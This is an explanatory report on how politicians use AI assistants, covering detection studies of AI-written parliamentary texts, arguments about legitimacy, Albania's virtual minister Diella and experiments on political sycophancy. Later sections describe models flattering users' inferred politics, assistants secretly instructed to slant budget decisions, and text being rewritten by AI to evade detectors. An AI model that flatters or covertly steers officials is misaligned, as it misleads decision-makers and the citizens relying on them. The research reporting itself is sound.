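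The researchers' universities were less careful with the figures. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) reports that 243 of about 4,200 British texts contained AI-assisted content, but around 95 of those would be false alarms if the 2021 error rate held throughout. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* gives the paragraph-level result, almost one motion in ten, and also says that the method was wrong only once on texts from 2021, but that single error comes from the whole-text test. News coverage went further from the evidence. The headline of Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) refers to speeches and laws, which the study did not examine.

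### What the trend can and cannot bear

The British jump in 2026 is based on few texts. The published rates imply about 330 statements in those four months, of which about 50 had at least one flagged paragraph and seven were flagged as a whole. A few prolific departments could have produced much of the rise. Sweden's increase is steadier and involves more texts, so it is better evidence of a trend.

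British written statements come from ministers, whose officials usually draft them, so the British figures are weak evidence about backbench MPs. Swedish motions come from members, although staff may write those too. The two parliaments should not be ranked, both because of this difference and because the order depends on the test, with Sweden having the higher rate for whole texts and Britain for paragraphs. Suvanto and colleagues also warn that differences between the languages, and in how well the models handle them, may affect the comparison.

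Human writing might also have changed since 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, found that style had drifted slowly for four decades, while vocabulary changed sharply only recently. Slow drift could explain some of the extra British flags in 2022, but it is a poor explanation for the rise in Sweden's whole-text rate from one motion in about 3,000 to one in 15 within four years.

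A person may have written a flagged paragraph and used an assistant only to polish it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that when models edited essays written by people, they removed the first-person voice and added words associated with formal, logical argument. The training examples in the parliamentary study were all either fully human or fully AI-written, so its classifier has no category for mixed text. It could give a minister's text the same score whether the minister asked an assistant to improve the grammar or to come up with a policy and justify it.

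The study's firmest result is that it found no declarations of AI use. The researchers searched the texts for "AI", "chatbot", "ChatGPT", "Claude", "Gemini" and similar terms, and read every text that contained one. The search could have missed a declaration in unusual words, but it is very unlikely to have missed hundreds. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, advises labelling AI-assisted documents, but its advice isn't binding, so failing to declare AI use did not necessarily break a rule.

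### Speeches and press releases

In September 2026 The Economist ran speeches, questions and comments of more than 100 words from several legislatures through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram classified as much as 20% of what members of Canada's House of Commons said in late 2025 as AI-generated, the second-highest rate in the comparison, according to *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026), a report from The Canadian Press. It flagged about one word in ten in British debates, according to *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), Jutarnji list's Croatian version of The Economist's article.

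Smith (2026), a Canadian parliamentary journalist, is hostile to MPs' use of AI in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos*, but suspects that the Canadian figure is too high. Members there read out talking points from their leaders' offices and speeches by civil servants, and a detector might mistake this rote prose for AI-written text. The objection is reasonable, and it can be tested by running the detector on speeches from before ChatGPT, when politicians also read out rote prose.

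Allen (2026), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, ran such a test in the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. He took 300 extracts from before ChatGPT's release and paired each with a later one of similar length and type. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged none of the earlier extracts and 43 of the later ones (14.3%). The rate among later extracts was 1% for 2024–25, 15% for early 2026 and 27% after the 2026 election. Allen cautions that the extracts do not represent all Senedd debate, and they cover only contributions in English. Still, if formulaic speech were causing false positives, Pangram should have flagged some of the earlier extracts too.

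In *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, Czuma (2026) counted em dashes in 146,239 press releases from 480 US congressional offices. Language models often put this long dash between words without spaces. Standard keyboards have no key for it, and the style guide that American press writers follow calls for spaces around a dash, so the unspaced form used to be uncommon in press releases.

| Year | Unspaced em dashes per 1,000 characters | Releases with at least one |
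|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.100 | 12.9% |
| 2022 | 0.104 | 12.9% |
| 2023 | 0.105 | 13.4% |
| 2024 | 0.116 | 14.7% |
| 2025 | 0.217 | 24.8% |

The dash became about twice as common in 2025, after four fairly stable years. In the 224 offices present every year, the rate rose from 0.103 in 2024 to 0.192 in 2025, so new offices alone do not explain the increase. Hyphens stayed about as frequent as before, so software was not simply turning them into dashes.

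The study failed one of the checks in Czuma's preregistered analysis plan. Press releases usually open with a place name and a dash, which the program was meant to remove, but a dash remained near the start of about 5% of releases, above the plan's limit of 2%. Most of these dashes have spaces around them, so the main count would exclude them, and they were most common in 2021, before the rise. The failure probably matters little, but under the study's rules it makes the result exploratory.

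A more serious rival explanation is that new staff may write differently, since January 2025 brought a new Congress and a new administration. The rise in dashes was about equally large in continuing Republican and Democratic offices, which is evidence against a purely partisan cause but does not rule out staff turnover. The share of releases containing a dash grew by about ten percentage points between 2024 and 2025, but that figure does not measure how many involved AI, because an assistant can write a release without dashes and some people have always used them.

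### What members and staff say they do

Detectors can find AI use only where AI-generated wording remains in a text, so they miss most of the advice legislators get from AI. Scott Reid, a Conservative MP in Canada, told The Canadian Press that he had consulted an AI tool during question period to find out which rule a heckler was breaking. No analysis of Hansard would reveal that, nor would it identify a legislator who asked an assistant how to vote and then explained the vote in her own words.

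Surveys could fill the gap, but the available figures cover staff more than members. An Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) document describes a 2025 survey at one National Assembly in which 41% of administrative staff used AI tools, most of them using ChatGPT weekly. Many wanted guidance on what they could do with public and non-public data. Administrative staff do not vote or write political speeches, so this figure can't be used to estimate members' use. The IPU's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026) reports that both staff and members are using commercial tools informally, ahead of their institutions' rules, but gives no proportion.

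Interviews suggest that AI use varies widely among MPs. The Canadian MP Sandra Cobena thinks everybody is using it, while her colleague Luc Berthold uses it for research and will borrow a sentence if it is good enough. Greg Fergus, a Liberal, says he wouldn't know how to use it. British MPs are similarly divided, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*. Members who talk to reporters about AI are not a random sample, and those who want to hide their use of it have reason to decline interviews.

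### Measuring a parliament and accusing a member

One can estimate the number of false alarms and subtract them from a statistic, as above, without knowing which texts they were, but an accusation has to be right about a particular text. Out of 1,000 British statements at the early 2026 rates, the classifier would flag about 155, of which about 20, or one in eight, would be false alarms. At the 2023 rates it would flag 44, and more than half of those would be false alarms. A flag was therefore weaker evidence in 2023, because fewer people were using AI.

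Better detectors reduce this problem. Pangram's maker puts its false-alarm rate at 0.01%, according to beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026), which reposts a report by the news site Semafor. Allen's test of 300 older extracts produced no false alarms, which fits that figure, but a sample of that size would probably produce none even if the true rate were ten times higher, at 0.1%. A low average rate can also hide higher rates for some people. Earlier research reviewed by Suvanto and colleagues suggests that detectors are biased against people writing in a second language and against neurodivergent writers. A member whose natural style resembles a model's might be flagged repeatedly, which would look like proof of AI use.

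Even when text is correctly flagged as AI-written, the flag does not identify who used the AI. It could have been the member, an aide, a civil servant or the party office that circulated the lines. The Economist still named individual MPs. One of those flagged denied using AI, and he and his assistant joked that his style often resembled it. Allen found this "wildly unconvincing". It does sound like an excuse, but an MP who naturally wrote that way would say roughly the same thing, and the text alone cannot show which is true.

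People cannot reliably identify AI-generated text unaided. Elin Jones, then the Senedd's presiding officer, said in June 2025 that she had begun a private game of guessing which speeches were AI-generated, and thought she had recently heard one. But in most of the experiments that Suvanto and colleagues review, people trying to identify AI-generated text did little better than chance.

The researchers' own classifier would let an accused member see which words counted against her, although that would not help her prove that she chose them. Members could also evade it. When the researchers asked Gemini to make the flagged sentence about peace and prosperity more human, it produced versions that scored just below zero, though they were much shorter. If a parliament punished members on such evidence, it would mostly catch the careless, because others would learn to ask the AI for another rewrite.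 It would be better to compare the rate of AI use detected across the whole chamber with the number of declarations, which was zero in these two parliaments.

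## Does consulting a chatbot make a decision less legitimate?

A decision becomes less legitimate if an official lets a chatbot make it, but not merely because the official consulted one. Most of the dispute concerns the cases in between, where an official still decides but relies heavily on what an assistant produced. A decision is legitimate if the person who made it had the right to make it for everybody, including those who disagree. Political scientists often divide legitimacy into three parts: whether citizens had a voice (input), whether the procedure was open and accountable (throughput), and whether the policy works (output) (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, *Democracy by algorithm?*, 2025). Critics of chatbots mostly argue from input and throughput, and defenders from output.

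### Voters chose a person

"We didn't vote for ChatGPT", the complaint against Kristersson in Sweden, is a short form of this argument:

1. Only somebody whom voters chose, directly or through their representatives, may decide a matter of state.
2. Voters chose the official and not the assistant.
3. So a decision lacks authority to the extent that the assistant made it.

The argument works against delegation, but it doesn't apply to an official who asks an assistant and then makes up her own mind. A critic who objects to that too would have to claim that officials may take advice only from people with a mandate, and no government has ever worked that way. Legal experts quoted in NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) point out that legislators often leave drafting to their staff, and that lobbyists frequently write bills that lawmakers adopt with few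 or no changes. In 2024 Alexander Kolodin, a Republican state representative in Arizona, used ChatGPT to help draft part of a bill on political deepfakes. If a bill written by an industry association becomes the legislature's own act once members vote for it, the same is true of Kolodin's bill.

The usual rejoinder is that advisers are people, whom others can name, question and dismiss. This is true of some advisers more than others.

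| | Staff adviser | Lobbyist | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders know who gave the advice? | Sometimes | Sometimes, where the law requires a register | Only if the official tells them |
| Can a committee question the source? | In many parliaments | Yes, if it invites or summons the lobbyist | It can repeat the prompt, but may get another answer |
| What follows bad advice? | The official can dismiss the adviser | The official can stop listening | The official can switch products |
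| Who else has a claim on the source? | The party, or the civil service | The paying client | The company that runs it |

Lobbyists do badly on this list, and so do the many civil servants who advise in confidence and leave the minister to answer for it. So an AI assistant is not the only unaccountable influence in a minister's office. But unlike a human adviser, it can't share the blame with the official who relied on it. That is a reason to hold the official fully responsible, as if she had written the advice herself, rather than to ban assistants.

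That only works if somebody can hold her responsible. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made this point when a Korean news agency asked her about President Lee's use of Gemini. She replied that the more powerful a person is, the more it matters that a network of other people holds that power to account (Bryson, 2026, *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*). She added that there is no simple way to monitor whether leaders use the tools well. On this view, a president's use of a chatbot is less worrying if the president faces a free press and an active parliament than if the president faces neither.

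A more ambitious reply is to reject the second premise, since perhaps a program could speak for voters better than their representative does. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero 2026) used data from an experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers chose between pairs of proposals drawn from 67 policies of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Six language models, fine-tuned on some of these choices, predicted others better than the simple rule that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing voters Bolsonaro's.

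A legislator could learn something from such predictions, since elections reveal very little about what her voters think of any one proposal. But predicting what people want doesn't give her their permission to act on it, just as forecasting an election correctly doesn't entitle a pollster to appoint the government. The participants were also volunteers, and their preferences between short policy statements may change after a debate about costs.

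### Reasons the official can defend

The mandate argument asks who decided. Another argument asks what the official can say afterwards:

1. Officials owe the people they govern reasons for their decisions.
2. A reason, in this sense, is a consideration that the official accepts and can defend against objections.
3. "The chatbot recommended it" is not a consideration about the matter in hand.
4. So an official who can offer nothing else has failed to give people what she owes them.

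The philosopher John Danaher developed a related worry about algocracy, or government by algorithm, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He modelled his argument on David Estlund's case against epistocracy, the rule of those who know most. Estlund argued that even if experts would decide better, other people can reasonably refuse to have them as rulers. Danaher worried that algorithms may likewise improve decisions while leaving people less able to take part in them or understand them. He considered both resisting and accommodating such systems, and doubted that either would succeed without giving up other things people value.

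Danaher wrote before chatbots were common, and an assistant differs from the systems he had in mind because it produces readable arguments. These help less than they seem to, because they may not match the calculation that produced the recommendation. Bryson similarly says that even when a chatbot names a source, there is no reason to believe its answer came from there. But she adds that anyone can check whether the source supports the claim, just as they could if a person had mentioned it. A minister who does this has her own reason for the decision, even if a chatbot first suggested it.

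This suggests testing a decision by whether the official could defend it without citing the tool. In the earlier example, a health minister must decide whether to close a rural hospital. She asks an assistant, which recommends closure because the hospital cannot fill its surgical posts. She confirms the vacancies with the hospital, asks the ambulance service about winter journeys, and closes the hospital. She passes the test because she can defend the closure in parliament using what the hospital and the ambulance service told her. She would fail if she could say only that the analysis favoured closure.

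The test has at least three difficulties. One is that an assistant can also write the defence, so a minister might recite five good arguments for closure that played no part in her decision. Follow-up questions help because somebody who has weighed a matter can usually say what would have changed her mind and answer an objection that was not in the briefing.

Another difficulty is that officials defer to experts all the time. A minister who limits fishing on the advice of marine scientists can't defend their population model, and few people mind. But she can explain that she trusts the scientists because they publish their methods and have rivals eager to find mistakes. An official could similarly justify relying on an assistant for a narrow task, such as sorting 1,200 consultation responses by subject, if staff had checked 100 of them. The official couldn't justify relying on it in this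 way to decide how much extra travel time is acceptable to save a given amount of money, because there is no record of correct answers to check against.

The last difficulty is that the duty to give reasons varies by office, so the test is strict for a minister who closes a hospital and fairly loose for a legislator who votes on its budget.

An official who passes the test should still disclose the tool. Bryson thinks people should always say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check the sources and the interpretation. A minister can pass the test and still be open about the tool by disclosing that an assistant found the figures and defending the decision on the figures themselves. Lee, by contrast, presented Gemini's answer as though it added authority.

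### The skill to judge

Relying on assistants might also gradually weaken lawmakers' skills and judgment. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that overreliance could "de-skill" lawmakers, who might never learn how to write laws. Cary Coglianese, who teaches law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, worries more about judgment. He said legislators who depend too much on AI may stop probing problems for themselves and start to leave that responsibility to the tools.

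Many legislators already don't draft their own bills, which weakens Calo's version as it does the mandate argument. These legislators have little of this skill to lose, but their staff have it and probably acquired it through the tedious work that AI assistants do best. A junior adviser who reads 1,200 consultation responses learns which groups exaggerate and which complaints keep coming back. If an AI assistant reads them instead, the minister gets her summary sooner, but in ten years the office may have nobody who can tell when a summary is wrong.

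Coglianese's version is more serious, because nobody else can make a legislator's judgments for her. It also explains why an assistant may be safe for one official to use but not for another. A minister who spent 20 years on health policy before chatbots existed will often notice when an answer is odd. Her successor, who learned the subject from the assistant, has less independent knowledge to check the answer against.

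Both professors are making predictions and report no measurements of lawmakers' skills. Finance ministers coped with spreadsheets, which is some reassurance, but a spreadsheet only does the arithmetic, and an assistant will also supply the argument. Losing skills doesn't make any particular decision illegitimate today. It makes officials less likely to be able to give their own reasons later, so it matters only to people who already accept that officials should be able to do so.

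### Why refusing help can also fail citizens

Defenders of AI use start from the premise that people are also entitled to properly informed decisions. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, an article on public attitudes, gives their main argument that MPs face a large volume of bills, public submissions and policy documents, and that AI could help them cope. It also quotes an opponent, the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat, who criticised colleagues for drafting speeches with ChatGPT and warned against outsourcing judgment to machines.

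At three minutes each, 1,200 consultation responses take 60 hours to read. A minister has a department to read them, but an opposition member with two aides will realistically read only the first hundred, or a summary sent by a lobby group. An assistant's summary may leave things out, as any summary does, but it should be compared with what the member would otherwise have read. An assistant might reduce the influence of unelected people on members with few staff, because those members would need lobbyists' summaries less.

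Coglianese also argues that AI could reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking. He told NPR that many people feel "somewhat of an ick factor" about laws that a non-human entity created, but that people have frailties and biases of their own. The benefit depends on the task. An assistant that compares a bill with existing statutes may catch a contradiction that a tired drafter missed. There is less reason to expect it to be free of prejudice. The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia said in a report carried by Channels TV that language models reflect the society whose text they learned from, and that to assume a machine has no biases "implies we must submit to the machine".

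Bryson's own habit is a partial remedy. When an answer is not easy to get, she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries, much as she would ask people with different academic backgrounds. An official could do the same in a few minutes. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people who reached their views separately, because developers train many models on much the same text.

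There is a good case for officials using chatbots for research, comparison and drafting. It is stronger for a backbencher than for a president, who can call almost any expert in the country. The case for delegating decisions to a chatbot is weak, because better output cannot make up for having nobody who answers for it, unless one thinks only results matter in politics. Legislation also has a safeguard that executive decisions often lack. A badly drafted bill still has to get past other members, some of whom have a reason to look for mistakes, while a minister's order may take effect the same afternoon.

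### Albania's AI minister

Albania appears to have gone much further than any of this. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced a computer program called Diella as a minister. Diella had begun that January as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's portal for public services. The Albanian government lists it as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. Rama promised that public tenders, in which companies bid for state contracts, would become "100% incorruptible".

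Diella is not legally a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the president's decree of 15 September approved a cabinet of 16 that did not include Diella. Article 2 of the decree made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". According to DW, Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. Three days after the decree, Rama played a video of Diella addressing parliament. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports his argument that the program could use his speaking time because it fell under his responsibilities. The opposition went to the Constitutional Court, asking who would answer for the program's decisions. BiEPAG (2025), a group of policy researchers on the Balkans, objected that the appointment had no constitutional basis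 and was made without public debate.

So Rama answers for Diella. According to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*, he said, "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" At a conference in Berlin, he announced 83 smaller assistants for members of parliament, which would record events and brief politicians on what they had missed. He also said that people should make the final decisions (Tirana Post, *Rama from Berlin*). In October 2025, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real role in decisions.

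By the following August the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By then prosecutors had accused senior officials of AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, and had charged the agency's director and deputy director. The contract for Diella was not among the suspect tenders, and nobody has shown that anyone tampered with the program. Still, whoever configures a program that judges bids has as much power as the official it replaces and is less visible than that official.

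On 17 November 2026, Rama's government presented a new centralised procurement system, which Diella introduced by video (JavaNews' *Më pak burokraci* (2026)). Rama said that everything would go through Diella, according to an Albanian report, Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike, Rama* (2026). A second virtual assistant, Gjoni, is to join Diella (24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026)). "Go through" could mean that Diella passes documents along or that it picks the winners, and only picking the winners would be delegation.

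Rama's promise and his legal defence conflict. If people still make every decision, they can still take bribes, and Diella adds at most a better record of what they did. If Diella makes the decisions, Rama has to answer for large numbers of contracts that he never considered and could not explain to a losing bidder. A decree can make a prime minister responsible for a program's choices, but he would still have no reasons to give for them. Albania has so far given a program the title of minister without clearly giving it the power. A minister elsewhere who signs whatever ChatGPT suggests lets a program with no official role make the decisions, which is worse for legitimacy and much harder to notice.

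### What people say they would accept

Governments need people to accept their decisions, although public opinion cannot settle whether a practice is legitimate. In November 2024, Pickering and colleagues surveyed people in Britain and Japan, using online panels that matched each population by sex, age and political orientation. They asked respondents to rate how much they would support two uses of AI in politics over the next few years, from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely").

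| | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents in the analysis | 990 | 2,117 |
| "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" (average) | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" (average) | 1.40 | 2.21 |

In Britain, nearly four in five people gave delegation the lowest possible score, and almost half gave assistance the same score. The average score for assistance was below the middle of the scale in both Britain and Japan, so *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* is generous in describing people there as open to MPs using AI as a tool. They were less hostile to assistance than to delegation, but in Japan the difference was small.

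The wording probably exaggerates the gap. The first item assumes that decisions would improve, and the second mentions robots, which nobody in parliament is proposing. The analysis also excluded about a quarter of the British respondents because they had skipped a question or answered "don't know", so the averages describe people with firmer views than the public as a whole. The survey is also two years old, and far fewer people then had watched a leader argue with the help of a chatbot.

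People who like AI are more willing to let politicians use it, but only slightly more willing to let it take over decisions. In Britain, each extra point of agreement, on a seven-point scale, that AI has many beneficial applications went with 0.23 points more support for assistance and 0.08 more for delegation. Other things being equal, the most convinced respondents therefore scored about 1.4 points higher than the least convinced on assistance and 0.5 higher on delegation. British graduates were more favourable than other people to assistance and less favourable to delegation. Many respondents thus seem to distinguish assistance from delegation, as the mandate argument does.

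Political leaning mattered less consistently. Right-leaning Britons were slightly more supportive of both uses. Pickering and colleagues also write that support in Japan is higher on the left, but they found no significant link there in their regressions.

In two earlier studies, public attitudes matched the philosophical dispute rather well. In Germany, König (2023) found that people who favour liberal or participatory forms of democracy were more sceptical of AI in political decisions, especially at higher levels of authority, while those who judge democracy by its results were more open to it. Horvath and colleagues (2023) showed people in Britain descriptions of AI-based public services with varying features. Support rose when a service was accurate and transparent and offered a way to appeal, and fell when private companies were involved. The experiment did not ask about politicians,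 but when a minister privately consults a commercial chatbot, a private company is involved, the process is not transparent, and the public has no way to appeal.

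## Can an AI assistant tilt state decisions without anyone noticing?

The reasons an official gives for a decision may seem to be her own but have come from an assistant that favoured one side. In experiments, slanted assistants have changed people's political choices, even among people who noticed the slant. Nobody has shown that a slanted assistant has changed a state decision. But a small tilt would be almost impossible to detect from the decisions alone, so the lack of proof is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

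A slant can get into an answer in four ways. The official may introduce it through the wording of her question or what the assistant has stored about her. The model may have acquired it in training. The company or public body that runs the assistant may add it, for instance through the system prompt. Or an outsider may plant it without the operator's knowledge. There is far more evidence about slant from users and training than about slant planted by outsiders.

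### The official's own view comes back

A minister inclined to close a rural hospital may write, "I think the hospital has to close. What are the main considerations?" This wording makes a sycophantic answer more likely. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models were much more sycophantic after statements than after questions, and even more so when the user wrote in the first person.

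An AI assistant may tilt its answers towards an official's politics even if she doesn't state a view. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that all 13 models tested shifted towards the politics implied by a label describing the user, although the prompt contained no opinion. Most also shifted towards a stated opinion, but one, Kimi K2.5, moved the other way. The model that responded most to labels was not the one that responded most to opinions, so an official can't tell from one quick test how an assistant will treat her.

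In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) measured how large the shift can be by putting survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and changing only a sentence about who was asking. The table covers the 500 questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans in earlier polls of the US public. Each range shows the lowest and highest results among the six models.

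| Who the prompt said was asking | Questions on which the answer was closer to Democrats' answers |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

So a conservative minister and her progressive opponent could ask the same question and each find that the assistant agreed with them. But these were multiple-choice questions asking for the model's view, and ministers presumably ask for facts and arguments more often.

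It is less clear that such agreement makes decisions worse. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports an experiment in which 557 people recruited online tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was "three even numbers", but many people's first guess in such tasks is narrower, such as "numbers rising by two". In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot, GPT-5.1, their guess and received another sequence. With the chatbot's ordinary behaviour, 5.9% of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the sequences were random even numbers.

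This happens because a sequence such as 8-10-12 fits both the guess and the true rule. It can't show which is right, but the participant counts it as support for the guess. Participants using the ordinary chatbot grew more confident without getting closer to the truth, even though nothing the chatbot told them was false. The same could happen to the minister. Suppose 20 regions have closed small hospitals and patients did well in six. If she asks for examples of successful closures, the assistant can correctly list all six, and each will make her surer that closures work, although they failed in most regions.

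Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, ranging from forecasting share prices to judging public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some decided after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some decided after talking to one told to be more sycophantic.

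The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, producing 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet people who used it and had started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not drive people apart. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% expected the chatbot to widen the gap.

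Participants seem to have taken useful facts from the chatbot and discounted its agreement with them. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy slightly. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than the others, which fits this explanation because frequent users would know better what to discount.

The two experiments probably had different results because the chatbot supplied different things. In the number task, it chose all the new evidence, and participants could not see that it had fitted the sequences to their guesses. In the other experiment, it mostly offered arguments, which people can recognise as one-sided. If so, a minister is better protected against a one-sided argument than against a one-sided choice of examples.

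Flattery may have other harms. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic replies about a personal conflict made people more certain they were right, by about one point on the rating scale, and less willing to repair the relationship. The replies also made them more willing to use the chatbot again. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison was with a chatbot instructed not to be sycophantic, so it does not show that people would have behaved better with no chatbot. None of these experiments set out to recruit officials, who know more about the topics they deal with than the participants did but may also be more used to people agreeing with them.

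### Leanings from training

An official who reveals nothing about herself still gets an answer with some political leaning. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites an audit in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire. All six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested also leaned left by default.

Part of this leaning may be sycophancy. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models who was probably asking the questions, most answers named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. When they asked what that person wanted to hear, the models chose the answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time. A left-leaning score on a questionnaire therefore doesn't show how an assistant will answer a conservative finance minister whose politics it has on file.

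A model's leanings on foreign policy may matter more to a government, because few people see the advice and mistakes can kill people. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios, expanded to 66,473 questions by swapping countries in and out. It was a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, and the company Scale AI. In one scenario, a state has declared a border treaty void because it considers the terms unequal, and the disputed area holds important natural resources. The model must advise the state either to accept the treaty or to send in troops.

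When the only choices were force and no force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were more restrained. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that all eight models in a later round gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) places DeepSeek V3, the newly added model, in the more escalatory group.

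The gap remained when Jensen and colleagues counted only the scenarios that all five countries shared, so differences in scenarios do not explain it. The models may have learned a fairly accurate picture of which states have used force in the past, which would be a good basis for forecasts but a poor one for advice. Another possible cause is that scholars write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) raised this hypothesis but did not test it.

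The models also chose the most interventionist option less often when Jensen and colleagues added a middle option. An aide can therefore change the advice by giving the assistant two options instead of three, even if the model is unbiased.

Foreign-policy questions seldom have a correct answer, which makes bias hard to define. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, dealt with this by comparing four models with United Nations Security Council records. In one test, a model voted as a permanent member on 66 failed draft resolutions, and the researchers compared its votes with the country's real ones. A vote in favour where the country had voted against scored +1, the reverse scored −1, and errors involving an abstention scored +0.5 or −0.5. Across five tests, the models made China and Russia look more obstructive, and the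 three Western members more supportive, than the reference standard did.

In one of those tests, the researchers took resolutions that had passed, told the models that a veto had blocked them, and asked who had probably cast it. The models named Russia disproportionately often. Choi and colleagues count this as bias, but Russia has cast more vetoes than any other member, so a well-informed diplomat might guess the same. The simulated votes are more convincing evidence because they can be checked against real ones. A foreign minister whose assistant overestimates her allies' support could go into a vote expecting backing she doesn't have.

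All these models are old by now, and today's assistants may lean differently, so it would be unwise to choose a product based on these rankings. But the models differed enough that a ministry could have unintentionally changed the advice it received by switching suppliers.

### How far a slanted assistant moves people

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing a political decision. The researchers recruited 299 Americans online, half Democrats and half Republicans, and asked each to play a mayor dividing leftover money among four services. Participants made a first allocation, discussed it with an assistant and then made a final one. Hidden instructions made the assistant liberal, conservative or neutral. The table gives the average change in each service's share of the money, in percentage points, when the assistant's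 politics opposed the participant's.

| Service | Democrats with a conservative assistant | Republicans with a liberal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All eight changes were in the direction of the assistant's bias. Four differed significantly from the changes among people who had talked to the neutral assistant: education in both groups, veterans among Democrats, and public safety among Republicans. These are big shifts for conversations in which participants sent an average of about five messages.

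Recognising the bias helped little, if at all. About 54% of participants with a slanted assistant correctly identified it as biased, and Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between their decisions and those of the participants who did not. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. There is weak evidence that people who said they knew more than most about AI were somewhat less affected.

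The slant came mostly from emphasis. All the assistants used similar persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values, but the conservative one focused more on safety and the liberal one more on fairness. A minister's staff could therefore check every fact in such an answer without detecting the slant.

A real mayor has to contend with a finance department and angry teachers, so her opinions might shift less than these participants' did. The study also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak model by present standards, and measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. Most importantly, the researchers added the bias deliberately, so the experiment is better evidence of what an operator could do with a hidden instruction than of what an assistant's ordinary biases do.

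### When the operator changes the tool

The US government's public chatbot has shown how difficult it is to tell whether an operator has intervened. Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 to help people find federal services, and its answers immediately contradicted him. According to *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026), the chatbot answered that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the 2020 election result. It also stated that the constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice.

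The answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked again about the election, and when asked whether Trump had been impeached, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer political questions. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that at about 9:15 the next morning, Lotz asked who had won and where Barack Obama was born, and got refusals to both questions. A colleague in Arkansas asked about the election and got the answer that Joe Biden had won. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting the original answers again.

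The headline on Weissert's report blamed the White House. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, said it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. It also noted that the chatbot was still contradicting Trump about inflation on 30 September. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information.

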